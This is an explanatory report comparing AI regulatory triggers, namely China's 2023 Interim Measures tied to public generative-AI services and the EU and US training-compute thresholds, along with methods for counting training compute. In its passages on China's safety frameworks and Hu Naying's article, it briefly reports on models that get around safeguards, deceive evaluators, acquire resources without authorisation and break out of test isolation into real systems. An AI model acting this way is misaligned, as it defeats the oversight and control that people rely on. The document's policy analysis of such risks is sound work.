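# What Should Trigger AI Regulation: Launching a Public Service or Crossing a Training-Compute Threshold

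## What a regulatory trigger is and how one can be judged

A regulatory trigger is the fact that brings an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the company that developed it, under a law. Governments have so far relied mostly on two such facts. China's 2023 measures on generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video) apply when a company offers such a service to the public in mainland China. The European Union, California and, for a time, the US federal government instead used a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California's is ten times higher, at 10^26.

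China's measures grew mainly out of concern about public content and social stability. They require a security assessment of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). The compute thresholds grew mainly out of concern about severe harm from very capable models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) addresses this concern and defines "frontier AI" by dangerous capabilities that could put public safety at severe risk.

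### What a trigger is not

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) distinguishes a law's trigger, which determines whether the law applies, from its substance, which determines how much or how little a company must then do. Arguments about AI law often conflate the two, but they need not concern the same thing. For example, a single model that crosses a compute threshold could subject its developer to duties that cover the whole firm, such as guarding against sabotage by its own staff. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules for the most advanced models by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the frameworks converge on duties but differ on what to govern, which means that much of the disagreement is about the trigger.

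A trigger also leaves open who must comply. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides the scope of a law into what it regulates, whom, where and when. A fact about a model can trigger duties for the model's developer, for a firm that built an application with it, or for the application's users. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the Chinese AlienChat case, in which a court convicted the developers of a chatbot application of producing obscene material. The court did not fault the developer of the underlying model, because it found that the application's own components had led the model to produce the material.

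A large number of multiplications does no harm in itself, so training compute is only indirectly linked to the harm that a law aims to prevent. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) divides the path from harm to legal duty into five questions for lawmakers: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric picks out those models, at what value of the metric the law should begin to apply, and what to require above that value. The trigger consists of the metric and the chosen value, and its worth depends on how well it stands in for the risks. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the legal research institute LawAI, describes compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk.

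That weakness is hardly disqualifying. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want lawmakers to stop relying on compute, grant that the law uses proxies all the time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, gives the example of US regulators treating a bank with $250 billion in assets as systemically important, although balance-sheet size is only a rough guide to the damage a failure would do.

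### Events, quantities and presumptions

A launch depends on what a company does with a model, while the compute used to train the model stays the same whether the company sells it, gives it away or shelves it. China's measures can therefore begin to apply to a model when it is launched as a public service, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

A trigger based on a quantity needs a threshold, which is always somewhat arbitrary because it divides models into two groups while most risks rise gradually. Thresholds also become outdated. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. LawAI recounts that commercial machines soon exceeded the figure, the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, and the metric itself eventually became obsolete. A launch trigger has no number to update, but its boundary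 is unclear, since someone has to decide whether a tool open to forty client companies, for example, counts as a service to the public.

Triggers also differ in how final they are. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023, developers of general-purpose models had to report to the government if their models exceeded an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, and not otherwise. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which puts the model in the class "with systemic risk". According to the consultancy EY (2025), the provider can send the European Commission arguments that its particular model poses no such risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept them. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this class on other grounds.

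LawAI calls the EU threshold sufficient but not necessary for coverage. "Sufficient" is slightly too strong, because companies can contest the presumption that they are covered. A fixed rule tells companies whether they are covered, but its errors remain until someone amends it. A presumption like the EU's lets a regulator correct errors case by case, if it has the staff and information to notice them.

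### Models, services, and how companies use them

A model is the trained core of an AI product, and a service is what people actually use. Laws have not drawn this boundary well. Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy documents and found no clear, consistent definition of either "AI model" or "AI system". They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (their arrangement), and that a system adds other components, including an interface for input and output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Regulating one may not change the other. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model. ChatGPT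 returned after OpenAI added disclosures, though the data may still have been embedded in the model.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model through methods such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Each time somebody uses the finished model, it has to be run, which engineers call inference. Third Way, a US think tank, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus; training compute excludes the moves made after training, when people use the model. This omission matters more than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from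 post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

Internal use means a company runs a model for its own purposes without offering it to outsiders. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets, and they note that leading developers are trying hard to automate large parts of AI research. The danger in such cases depends on both the model and the systems, strategies and staff around it, and there are no customers to complain if something goes wrong.

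The reverse case is a developer that publishes its model's weights, or trained parameters, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Meta's Llama 3.3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 are examples. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can watch how people use the model and cut off an abuser, but one that publishes them often has little idea who is using the model or for what. IISD, summarising the 2026 safety report, notes that misuse of models with published weights is harder to prevent and to trace. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put these models less than a year behind the leading closed models. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will appear in a downloadable one within about a year.

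### Five tests

A trigger fails most seriously when it leaves a dangerous system outside the law. The opposite failure is over-inclusion, which Schuett defines as covering cases that do not need regulation given the law's objective. Avoiding these failures is the first two tests of a trigger, and doing better on one usually means doing worse on the other. Heim and Koessler note that a low compute threshold may cover too many models and a high one too few, and that the risk from models of a given size is highly uncertain. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, acknowledges that some models below the Act's threshold may also pose systemic risk, for example through their reach or through scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and act.

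Small changes of wording can shift a law between covering too much and covering too little. LawAI compares two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The May version covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* one that could reasonably be expected to perform as well, so that efficient models would also be covered. The final version covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations *and* at a cost above $100 million, so that the bill would not cover cheap models as the price of computing fell.

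The third test is how early a trigger applies, which limits the duties a law can impose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls this "determination time". A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model only once it exists and measure its effects on society only after release. Rules about training data make little sense for a company that learns after deployment that the law covers it. The EU makes use of early compute estimates. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a provider should notify the authorities within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold, because companies allocate computing resources well in advance. A public launch comes near the end of development, so a trigger tied to it applies only after any danger from training or internal use has arisen.

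A trigger can also be judged by whether an outsider can verify that it applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and the widespread "null compliance" that followed. Anyone can see a public launch, but training compute is harder to verify, and there is some disagreement about how much harder. Heim and Koessler think that firms that rent out computing power could confirm the totals without learning a developer's secrets. This would not work for a developer that owns its data centres. The California report is more guarded and says that verification may require the ability to monitor a developer's computing resources.

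The last test is how easily a company can avoid the trigger, and what it gives up by doing so. Heim and Koessler argue that compute does well on this test. With the same algorithms, a developer that uses less compute gets a less capable model, and so probably a less dangerous one, whereas it could change its score on a particular benchmark without changing the model much. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more sceptical because they think companies could exploit the definitions, such as whether to count failed training runs or the computation spent on generating synthetic data. Companies would have a reason to choose the answers that keep a model just under the threshold. A public-service trigger is simpler to avoid, since the company only has to not launch the service. It forgoes the revenue from public users but keeps a model with all its abilities.

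### Five invented systems

The following systems are hypothetical, and their dangers are assumed. In reality, people often disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

- A small public chatbot. A recipe website offers it to anyone, including people in mainland China and the EU. Its developer spent 10^22 FLOP on training. It cannot help anybody cause severe harm, so a law against severe harm that covered it would be over-inclusive. A law about what the public reads might have good reason to cover it.
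- A very large model kept for internal use. A company with billions of dollars in revenue trained it with 10^27 FLOP. It can find and exploit flaws in other organisations' software without human help. Only employees have access, and the company has no plans to release it.
- A capable model trained cheaply. A start-up spent 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU figure, and used better algorithms and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model). It performs as well as models trained with 10^26 FLOP, dangerous abilities included, and the start-up sells access to it.
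- A specialised biological model. A university laboratory trained it with 10^24 FLOP, almost entirely on DNA and protein sequences. It cannot hold a conversation, but in expert hands it could help to make a pathogen more dangerous.
- A modified copy of a model with published weights. A company trained the original with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and published it with safeguards. Somebody with no connection to the company downloaded it, spent 10^20 FLOP on fine-tuning that removed the safeguards, and now passes the copy around privately.

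## China's trigger: offering generative AI to the public

China's first binding rules on generative AI are usually called the Interim Measures. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Article 2 contains the trigger. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides an English translation titled *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

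### The four elements of Article 2

The Measures apply when somebody uses generative AI technology to provide a service to the public in mainland China. All four elements must be present: generative AI, a service, the public, and mainland China.

"Generative AI technology" means models and related technologies that can produce content such as text, images, audio or video (Article 22). The definition sets no minimum size or capability, so it covers both a model that cost a few hundred dollars to train and the most capable model in the country. It doesn't cover a face-recognition system, which identifies faces but doesn't generate content. A side-by-side text by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, *Comparison of the Interim Measures with the Consultation Draft* (2023), shows that the April 2023 draft also listed code. The final version dropped the word but probably still covers coding assistants,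 since its list ends with "other content".

The second element is a service, so training or owning a model is not enough. The provider can be an organisation or an individual, and Article 22 includes services provided through a programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. The text sets no condition on price or number of users.

The Measures do not define "the public", which causes most of the uncertainty about the trigger. The draft left open whether the rules would cover a service that a developer licensed to a single Chinese company for that company's own use. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which compares the draft and final versions, Sun and Zeng think the final text only partly answers this question. For further guidance, they point to an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account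 that supports internal use and the supply of generative AI from one organisation to another. The opinion is a helpful hint about how the regulator thinks, but it doesn't have the force of a rule.

The last element is that the audience must be in mainland China, whatever the company's nationality or the location of its servers. "Mainland" excludes Hong Kong and Macao, so a chatbot offered only to users in Hong Kong would not meet the condition.

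The end of Article 2 exempts industry associations, enterprises, education and research institutions, public cultural bodies and related professional bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without providing it as a service to the mainland public. The exemption applies regardless of the purpose of the work. A bank can use a model commercially and remain exempt as long as only its staff use it, whereas a university is subject to the Measures if it opens an experimental chatbot to anyone on the internet. The exemption is largely redundant, because an organisation that doesn't serve the public already fails the third element, but it gives a company's lawyers an explicit provision to cite.

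### What changed after the April 2023 draft

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023, took comments until 10 May and approved a final version internally on 23 May. This was very fast for a regulation on a new technology, but the text still changed a good deal.

The draft already referred to the mainland public, though accounts of the change sometimes suggest that it applied to everyone. It covered those who "research, develop or use" generative AI products to serve that public, so a laboratory building such a product was arguably under the rules from the start. The final text deleted "research" and "develop" from the scope and added the exemption. Reuters' *China publishes interim rules on generative AI* described this as clarifying what regulators would target, which seems about right.

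A second change narrowed the rules further. Article 6 of the draft required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, as the Library of Congress notes. Article 17 of the final text requires an assessment only from services that could influence or mobilise public opinion. Duan, Cai and Jin's *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (2023) describes Article 17 as restricting the scope. *Full steam ahead* (2023), a commentary by the British law firm Slaughter and May, calls it a tightening of the draft, but this seems mistaken, since the draft had required an assessment of all public services.

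Duan and his co-authors, who are lawyers in China, credit public comments for the regulators' decision to narrow the rules. In their account, leaving out research greatly reduced the burden on companies that were still building models, and leaving out internal use reassured the many firms that wanted AI to make their offices more efficient. Sun and Zeng likewise attribute several changes to feedback from industry and legal experts, including companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime and research institutes tied to government ministries. They present this as likely, since the CAC did not publish its reasoning on each comment.

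Economic concerns also influenced the Measures. Reuters linked the softer text to the end of Beijing's long crackdown on technology companies, whose help the government wanted with a slow recovery after Covid. Duan and colleagues also cite American restrictions on advanced chips, to which the Measures respond by encouraging domestic chips, shared computing resources and public training data. The final version also includes a new article stating that the state gives equal weight to development and security.

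These reasons all concern cost and growth, and none is a finding that a model is harmless until its developer launches it. In the spring of 2023 the main worry was what a chatbot might tell millions of people, so it made sense for regulation to start at launch. The narrower scope therefore isn't evidence that Chinese regulators considered the dangers of unreleased models and dismissed them.

### The second condition: public opinion and social mobilisation

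A service that meets Article 2 must follow the general rules of the Measures, such as those on prohibited content, labelling and complaints. Article 17 adds two heavier requirements, a security assessment and a filing with the regulator, for the subset of these services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity".

The phrase is older than generative AI. A 2018 CAC regulation on security assessments used it for forums, blogs, chat groups, short-video platforms, livestreams, and any other online service that lets the public express opinions or can mobilise people for a specific activity. The concern was that a message could spread from one user to very many others before the authorities could react.

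A chatbot fits this definition awkwardly because each user's conversation with it is private. But one model answers political questions from millions of people, and they can post its answers on public forums. A cautious company would assume that a general-purpose chatbot qualifies, and early evidence suggests that companies did. Sun and Zeng report that eleven companies had completed filings by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the Measures took effect. They add that some may have filed without being required to, to reduce their legal risk later.

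The filing has two forms. Article 17 refers to algorithm filing, a procedure from China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, in which a company describes its algorithm to the regulator. The CAC also runs a filing process for generative AI services themselves, and its published totals count those services. It is somewhat unclear whether filing amounts to a licence. Duan and colleagues noted in 2023 that no law required an administrative licence for generative AI services themselves, yet the report that Sun and Zeng cite described the eleven companies as having "received approval". The distinction would matter little to a company that cannot comfortably launch until its filing is complete.

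The legal trigger is the offer to the public, but a company that must prepare an assessment will deal with the regulator some time before that. The regulator therefore sees some models before their launch, though a developer with no plan to launch never has to start this process.

The CAC publishes the totals every few months. Its latest, *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026), reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications or functions had completed registration, a lighter procedure with the regulator's local offices for products that call an already filed model directly, through an API or otherwise. The figures at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filings therefore rose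 by 497 in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025, and total registrations more than doubled.

| | Filed services | Registered applications or functions |
|---|---|---|
| Total at end of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| Added in September and October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
| Total at 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The new filings for September and October include one service that offers human-like interaction and three that run on the phone itself, so apparently a company can't avoid the filing system just by moving the model from its data centre to the customer's phone. The totals do not measure how many services meet Article 2, because a small public service without influence on public opinion would fall under the Measures but appear in neither column.

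### Cases near the boundary

A tool for a firm's own staff is the easiest case. The exemption covers enterprises that use generative AI without serving the public, and the expert opinion on the CAC's account supports internal use. Cases are harder when customers are involved. If an insurer's employees use a model to draft letters, which they check and send, customers receive text from the model but the insurer is still its only user. If the insurer offers the same model to customers through a chat window on its website, it is serving the public.

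The Measures are harder to apply to a model sold to businesses through an API. Article 22 counts supply through an API as a way of providing a service, but Article 2 still requires that the service reach the public. The sensible reading is that coverage depends on who ultimately uses the service. A supplier does not become a provider to the public when a hospital uses its API to summarise the hospital's own records. If a company builds a consumer app on the same API, that company serves the public, whether or not its supplier also does.

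The registration procedure gives model suppliers a reason to file even if they don't serve consumers directly. An app that calls a filed model can use the lighter local procedure, and once online it must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. An app built on an unfiled model has no number to display. A supplier that wants to sell to consumer companies will therefore probably file. One that sells only to hospitals, banks and factories for internal use may well stay outside the system, however capable its model is.

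Article 2 doesn't set a number of testers or a length of time at which a closed beta, in which a company tries out a product on a limited group before launch, becomes an offer to the public. A beta with twenty paid testers under contract looks like part of development, while one with a waiting list that any resident of China can join looks like an offer to the public. Most betas are somewhere in between, and a company gains from calling its early launch a test. Since the Measures don't define "the public", the regulator can decide such cases as they arise, which gives it flexibility but leaves the company with a risk.

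The Measures do not cover a Chinese company that offers its chatbot only abroad, even if its engineers and data centres are all in China, because its users are not in the mainland. Other Chinese laws, such as those on data, may still apply. This limit makes sense for a law about what the mainland public reads. It would be odd in a law meant to control dangerous capabilities, because a model that can help somebody break into computers is no safer when its customers live abroad.

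Sun and Zeng read Article 2 as covering any generative AI service that the mainland public can access, even if the provider is abroad. That reading may be slightly too broad, because it would be strange to say that a company provides a service to people it tries to keep out. OpenAI, for example, did not accept registrations from China, but people got in by buying foreign-registered accounts, some of which were on sale on the shopping site Taobao soon after ChatGPT appeared.

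Article 20 makes it less important whether a foreign company meant to serve China. If a service from outside the mainland doesn't comply with Chinese law, the CAC can notify other bodies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures", which in practice means blocking it. The CAC can do this without the company's cooperation and without settling what the company intended.

China can more easily enforce its rules against Chinese firms that offer a foreign model to local users. Duan and colleagues conclude that a domestic provider that embeds a foreign service in its own product must comply with the Measures and can face penalties if it does not. Such products faced pressure even before the Measures took effect. Xie and Zhao (2023), in *A Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment for Generative AI Services*, report that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store removed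 nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. The store told the developers that they lacked the necessary licences and referred them to China's rules on deep synthesis, the official term for AI-generated or AI-altered media.

Foreign companies can also file their services. Apple Intelligence, Apple's generative AI service, has completed filing for use on iPads and laptops, according to a headline dated 9 November 2026 on the page of *CAC: 133 New Generative AI Services Complete Filing in September and October* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

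The last uncertain case is a developer that publishes a model's weights but runs no service. Whether this counts as providing a service is a separate question, and the answer depends on what other people do with the weights.

### A trigger that ignores capability

The recipe website's chatbot, one of the five invented systems, is harmless but meets all four elements of Article 2. The Measures would still cover it if its model were a hundred times smaller.

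Article 17 reduces the burden somewhat, because whether a service needs a security assessment depends on its possible influence on the public. The owner of a chatbot that discusses only dumplings could argue that it needs no assessment, since it has no obvious capacity for social mobilisation. That argument gets weaker if the owner adds a forum where users share recipes and opinions. The forum adds nothing to what the model can do, but it lets users reach one another, which matters under the 2018 definition. A weak model that comments on the news could therefore need an assessment, while a strong model that finds software flaws and is sold to a few companies for internal use does not.

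Using public release as the trigger is defensible because a small model can defame someone, invent medical advice or produce illegal pornography, and training compute would be a poor guide to which models do. Articles 3 and 16 also require regulators to manage services by category and grade, so they can treat a recipe chatbot more lightly than a national news assistant. As a trigger for a law against catastrophic harm, however, public release covers a great many harmless systems but not the very large internal model from the same set of examples.

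### Does China leave research unregulated?

Despite the exemption, Chinese AI developers face constraints before launch, some of them in the Measures themselves. Article 7 requires providers, in pre-training and later training, to use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it, and work to improve the quality of the data. Article 8 adds rules for the people who label data during development. These duties fall on providers, so a laboratory that never launches is not bound by them. A company that intends to launch has to consider them during training, because it can't easily fix the data afterwards.

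A national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gives more detail on the same duties, such as procedures for keeping personal information out of training data. Its translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, question how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, given the fierce competition and rapid succession of models in China. The standard applies to generative AI services and mostly addresses risks from data and content.

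The exemption also frees an organisation only from the Measures. Sun and Zeng point out that the older rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis apply to services whether individuals, enterprises or the public use them. An AI tool sold only to companies can therefore fall outside the 2023 Measures but still be covered by an earlier regulation. The older rules also apply only once there is a service, and they deal with the spread of information and synthetic media, so they generally don't cover a model still in training.

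#### Ethics review

The clearest case of a rule that applies to research is a separate instrument, the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), which the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued in 2023. The Measures are binding, have been in force since 1 December 2023, and apply before the research begins. An organisation whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive fields must set up an ethics committee. For a short list of activities, the organisation must also ask a local or ministerial authority to arrange a second review by experts.

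Two items on that list are relevant to advanced AI. One is the development of algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness. This is nearly the same concern as in Article 17, but applied during development rather than at launch. The other is the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

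The second item might cover the internal model that finds and exploits software flaws by itself, if someone classified it as a decision-making system for a risky setting. But the rules contain no capability test or compute threshold that requires this classification, and the organisation's own committee reviews the project first. The list doesn't name catastrophic risk from AI, so reviewers can reasonably differ on whether to consider it.

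In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a nonbinding draft of ethics measures specifically for AI and invited comments. The draft extended the same approach: committees would review AI research and development, and experts would conduct a further review of listed activities. It treated controllability as one of several ethical concerns, along with fairness and transparency, and did not define its scope by catastrophic harm.

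#### The Cybersecurity Law

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, ranks above all of these instruments because the national legislature passed it. It is binding and, for the first time, includes an article on AI. Under that article, the state supports basic research and algorithm development, builds up training data and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision.

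These are tasks for the government. The article gives later AI safety rules a legal basis, which may turn out to be its main importance, but it creates no duty for a developer that starts a large training run, and it does not single out catastrophic risk. AI companies that operate networks also have the law's ordinary security duties, which protect systems and data and apply equally to network operators with no AI.

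#### The safety frameworks

China addresses catastrophic risk most directly in non-binding documents. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version in 2025. Framework 2.0 covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about weapons. It provides guidance for developers and users at every stage, with no penalties.

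TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) succeeded it in September 2026. According to its preface, models are beginning to optimise and improve themselves, and the speed and direction of progress might exceed human foresight and control. One of its five principles is preventing loss of control, and one chapter has guidelines for the research and development of models. Zheng (2026), in *Preventing AI "Loss of Control"*, a commentary in the Chinese press, lists some of the behaviour that the framework treats as a risk: acquiring resources without authorisation, getting around safeguards, deceiving evaluators and breaking out of isolation. A model can do all of these things before any member of the public has used it.

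Framework 3.0 thus covers the period that the Interim Measures leave out, and it addresses the relevant dangers. But its stated aim is to build a practical consensus, and a company can disregard it without breaking the law. Zheng reports that the framework grades an AI system's risk by the setting in which people use it, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The intelligence criterion could in principle cover a powerful model that nobody outside the company has seen, but a binding rule would need to turn that criterion into a measurable test.

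Chinese specialists have noticed this shortfall. Hu Naying works on safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Hu's article *AI Boundary-Crossing Warning* (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, October 2026) discusses several foreign incidents in which frontier models broke out of their tests and entered real systems. Hu adds that some models attacked real systems under specific conditions in the institute's own tests. Hu acknowledges that China's methods for evaluating models during research and testing need further work, and calls for risk management to extend to those stages and for clear responsibility for the safety of high-risk training and tests. Hu's call for clear responsibility suggests that Chinese law does not yet assign it well.

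#### Rules in preparation

*Mastering the Thousand-Li Horse of AI* (Meng, 2026), an opinion article from the *People's Daily*, mentions that the authorities have commissioned a mandatory national standard on basic safety requirements for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software and other tools. The standard would be binding once it is complete and in force. Its title refers to agent applications, which suggests that it will start from products in use. That would help against an agent that exceeds its permissions in someone's payment system, but it might do little about a model still in training.

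China has no national AI law, as Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) confirmed on 4 November 2026. The day before, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, promised faster work on a basic and comprehensive law and spoke of safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. These plans are not yet binding. Phoenix's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026), which covers the same briefing, reports that developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose dangers, incidents and vulnerabilities, with transition periods and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) to limit the burden.

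Phoenix also reports that China's new five-year plan mentions exploring "trigger-based supervision". The plan lists it alongside sandboxes, as a way to tolerate and correct mistakes within controllable limits. The term seems to mean that officials hold back until something prompts them to step in, and Phoenix's report mentions no compute or capability threshold that would do so.

Provincial and city legislatures are also writing AI rules. *Local Governments Scout the Way for AI Legislation* (2026), from the Chinese news magazine Outlook, presents these as trials for national regulation. Academics have drafted complete national laws. Sun and Zeng observed in 2023 that one of these, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model law, did not appear to be limited to services for the public, and they warned that future Chinese regulation might not be either. The model law has no legal force. Still,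 a law covering the whole life cycle of AI would have to apply before launch, so it would need a different trigger. Wang's remarks, as Caixin reported them, did not specify one.

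## How training compute is counted and why lawmakers chose it

A developer can calculate training compute from the design of the model or from the chips that trained it. For most language models the first method is a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The number of training tokens is the amount of text the model processes during training, counting repeats.

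### Where the 6 comes from

In training, the model reads some text and predicts the next token. This step, the forward pass, takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. This backward pass takes about four operations per parameter, two to carry the error back to earlier layers and two to calculate the change to the parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter for every token.

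In 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that it had trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and about 38% of the American one.

The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text. This computation grows with the length of the text. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) calculated the Llama figure in more detail and got 4.06 × 10^25, so the formula's result was only about 6% too low. The error would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

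A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count in the formula. For a model that has a trillion parameters but activates 50 billion for each token, the parameter count in the formula is 50 billion.

### Counting from the chips

The second method multiplies the number of chips the developer used, the number of seconds they ran, the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second, and the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips achieved. Utilisation in language-model training is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

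The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include worked examples of both methods. In one, a small language model took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The same method can check the Llama figure. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is plausible, since large runs usually last two to four months.

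The two methods rarely agree exactly. Across 23 models with enough public information, Erben and colleagues found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both figures and use the geometric mean. The European Commission lets a developer choose its method and accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. Errors of this size matter only near the threshold of 10^25, where a developer could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a run that really took 1.04 × 10^25.

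Chips can also work faster by using less precise numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and so does *Measuring Training Compute*, a set of counting principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Otherwise a developer could reduce its total just by switching number formats.

### The argument for compute, premise by premise

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using compute as a trigger. It rests on four premises, and some are stronger than others.

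*More compute has tended to bring more capability.* The evidence comes from scaling laws, which are observed relationships between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Loss falls quite smoothly as compute rises, but useful abilities improve less regularly. On some tasks, larger models did worse before even larger ones improved, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Compute is therefore a better guide to a model's general capability than to whether it can do a particular dangerous task, and newer training methods have made it a weaker guide even to general capability.

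*More capability brings more potential harm.* Many abilities can be used for good or harm. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help people fix them or exploit them. A more capable model could also do more damage if it pursued goals its developer did not intend. And people use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure can do more harm. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that capable models may also fail less, because they may be more accurate and harder to trick. They think nobody can yet say which effect on failures is larger. The premise seems stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents, though the harm from misuse also depends on who wants to attack and how well society can defend itself.

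*Developers can estimate compute before and during training.* This is probably the strongest premise, since companies must plan large runs in advance. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer has a rough architecture and data plan one to three months before training, and a reliable compute estimate when it commits the chips, at most two weeks before the start. A law can therefore require developers to protect a model from theft during training.

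*Few developers can afford large runs.* In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. These figures cover only chip rental for the final run, at a price they call optimistic, and leave out staff and experiments. A high threshold therefore spares most universities and small companies, but it will spare fewer of them as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $7 million run would cost about $1.3 million five years later.

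#### A first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and argue that it should serve as a first filter to pick out a small number of models for closer scrutiny. They don't conclude that a model above the threshold is dangerous.

Crossing the line should therefore require the developer to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results, rather than the compute figure, should determine most of the safeguards. Some precautions, such as strong security for the weights, can apply from the start, but a developer should be able to drop them if the model proves not to need them. Heim and Koessler compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before it does a full ecological risk assessment. They would also apply most AI law, including rules on discrimination, copyright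 and liability, regardless of compute.

The two-stage design handles over-inclusion well, because closer scrutiny can clear a harmless model that crossed the threshold. It helps much less with dangerous models below the threshold, because they don't receive that scrutiny. Heim and Koessler propose adding other metrics, such as capability tests or the number of users, as compute becomes less reliable. Until a regulator does so, the filter works only if the most dangerous models are also among those trained with the most compute.

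*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research organisation Epoch AI with policy staff at Google DeepMind, starts from a more sceptical position but reaches a similar view. It argues that compute can still help in choosing which models deserve scrutiny, but warns that it could fail even at this if the operations that laws count account for less and less of what makes models capable.

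The case for using compute doesn't determine where the threshold should be. The researcher Sara Hooker has objected that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues broadly agree, and think the EU's figure of 10^25 was probably meant to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. The American figure of 10^26 was aimed more at future models. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model that reached it by July 2024.

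### What belongs in the total

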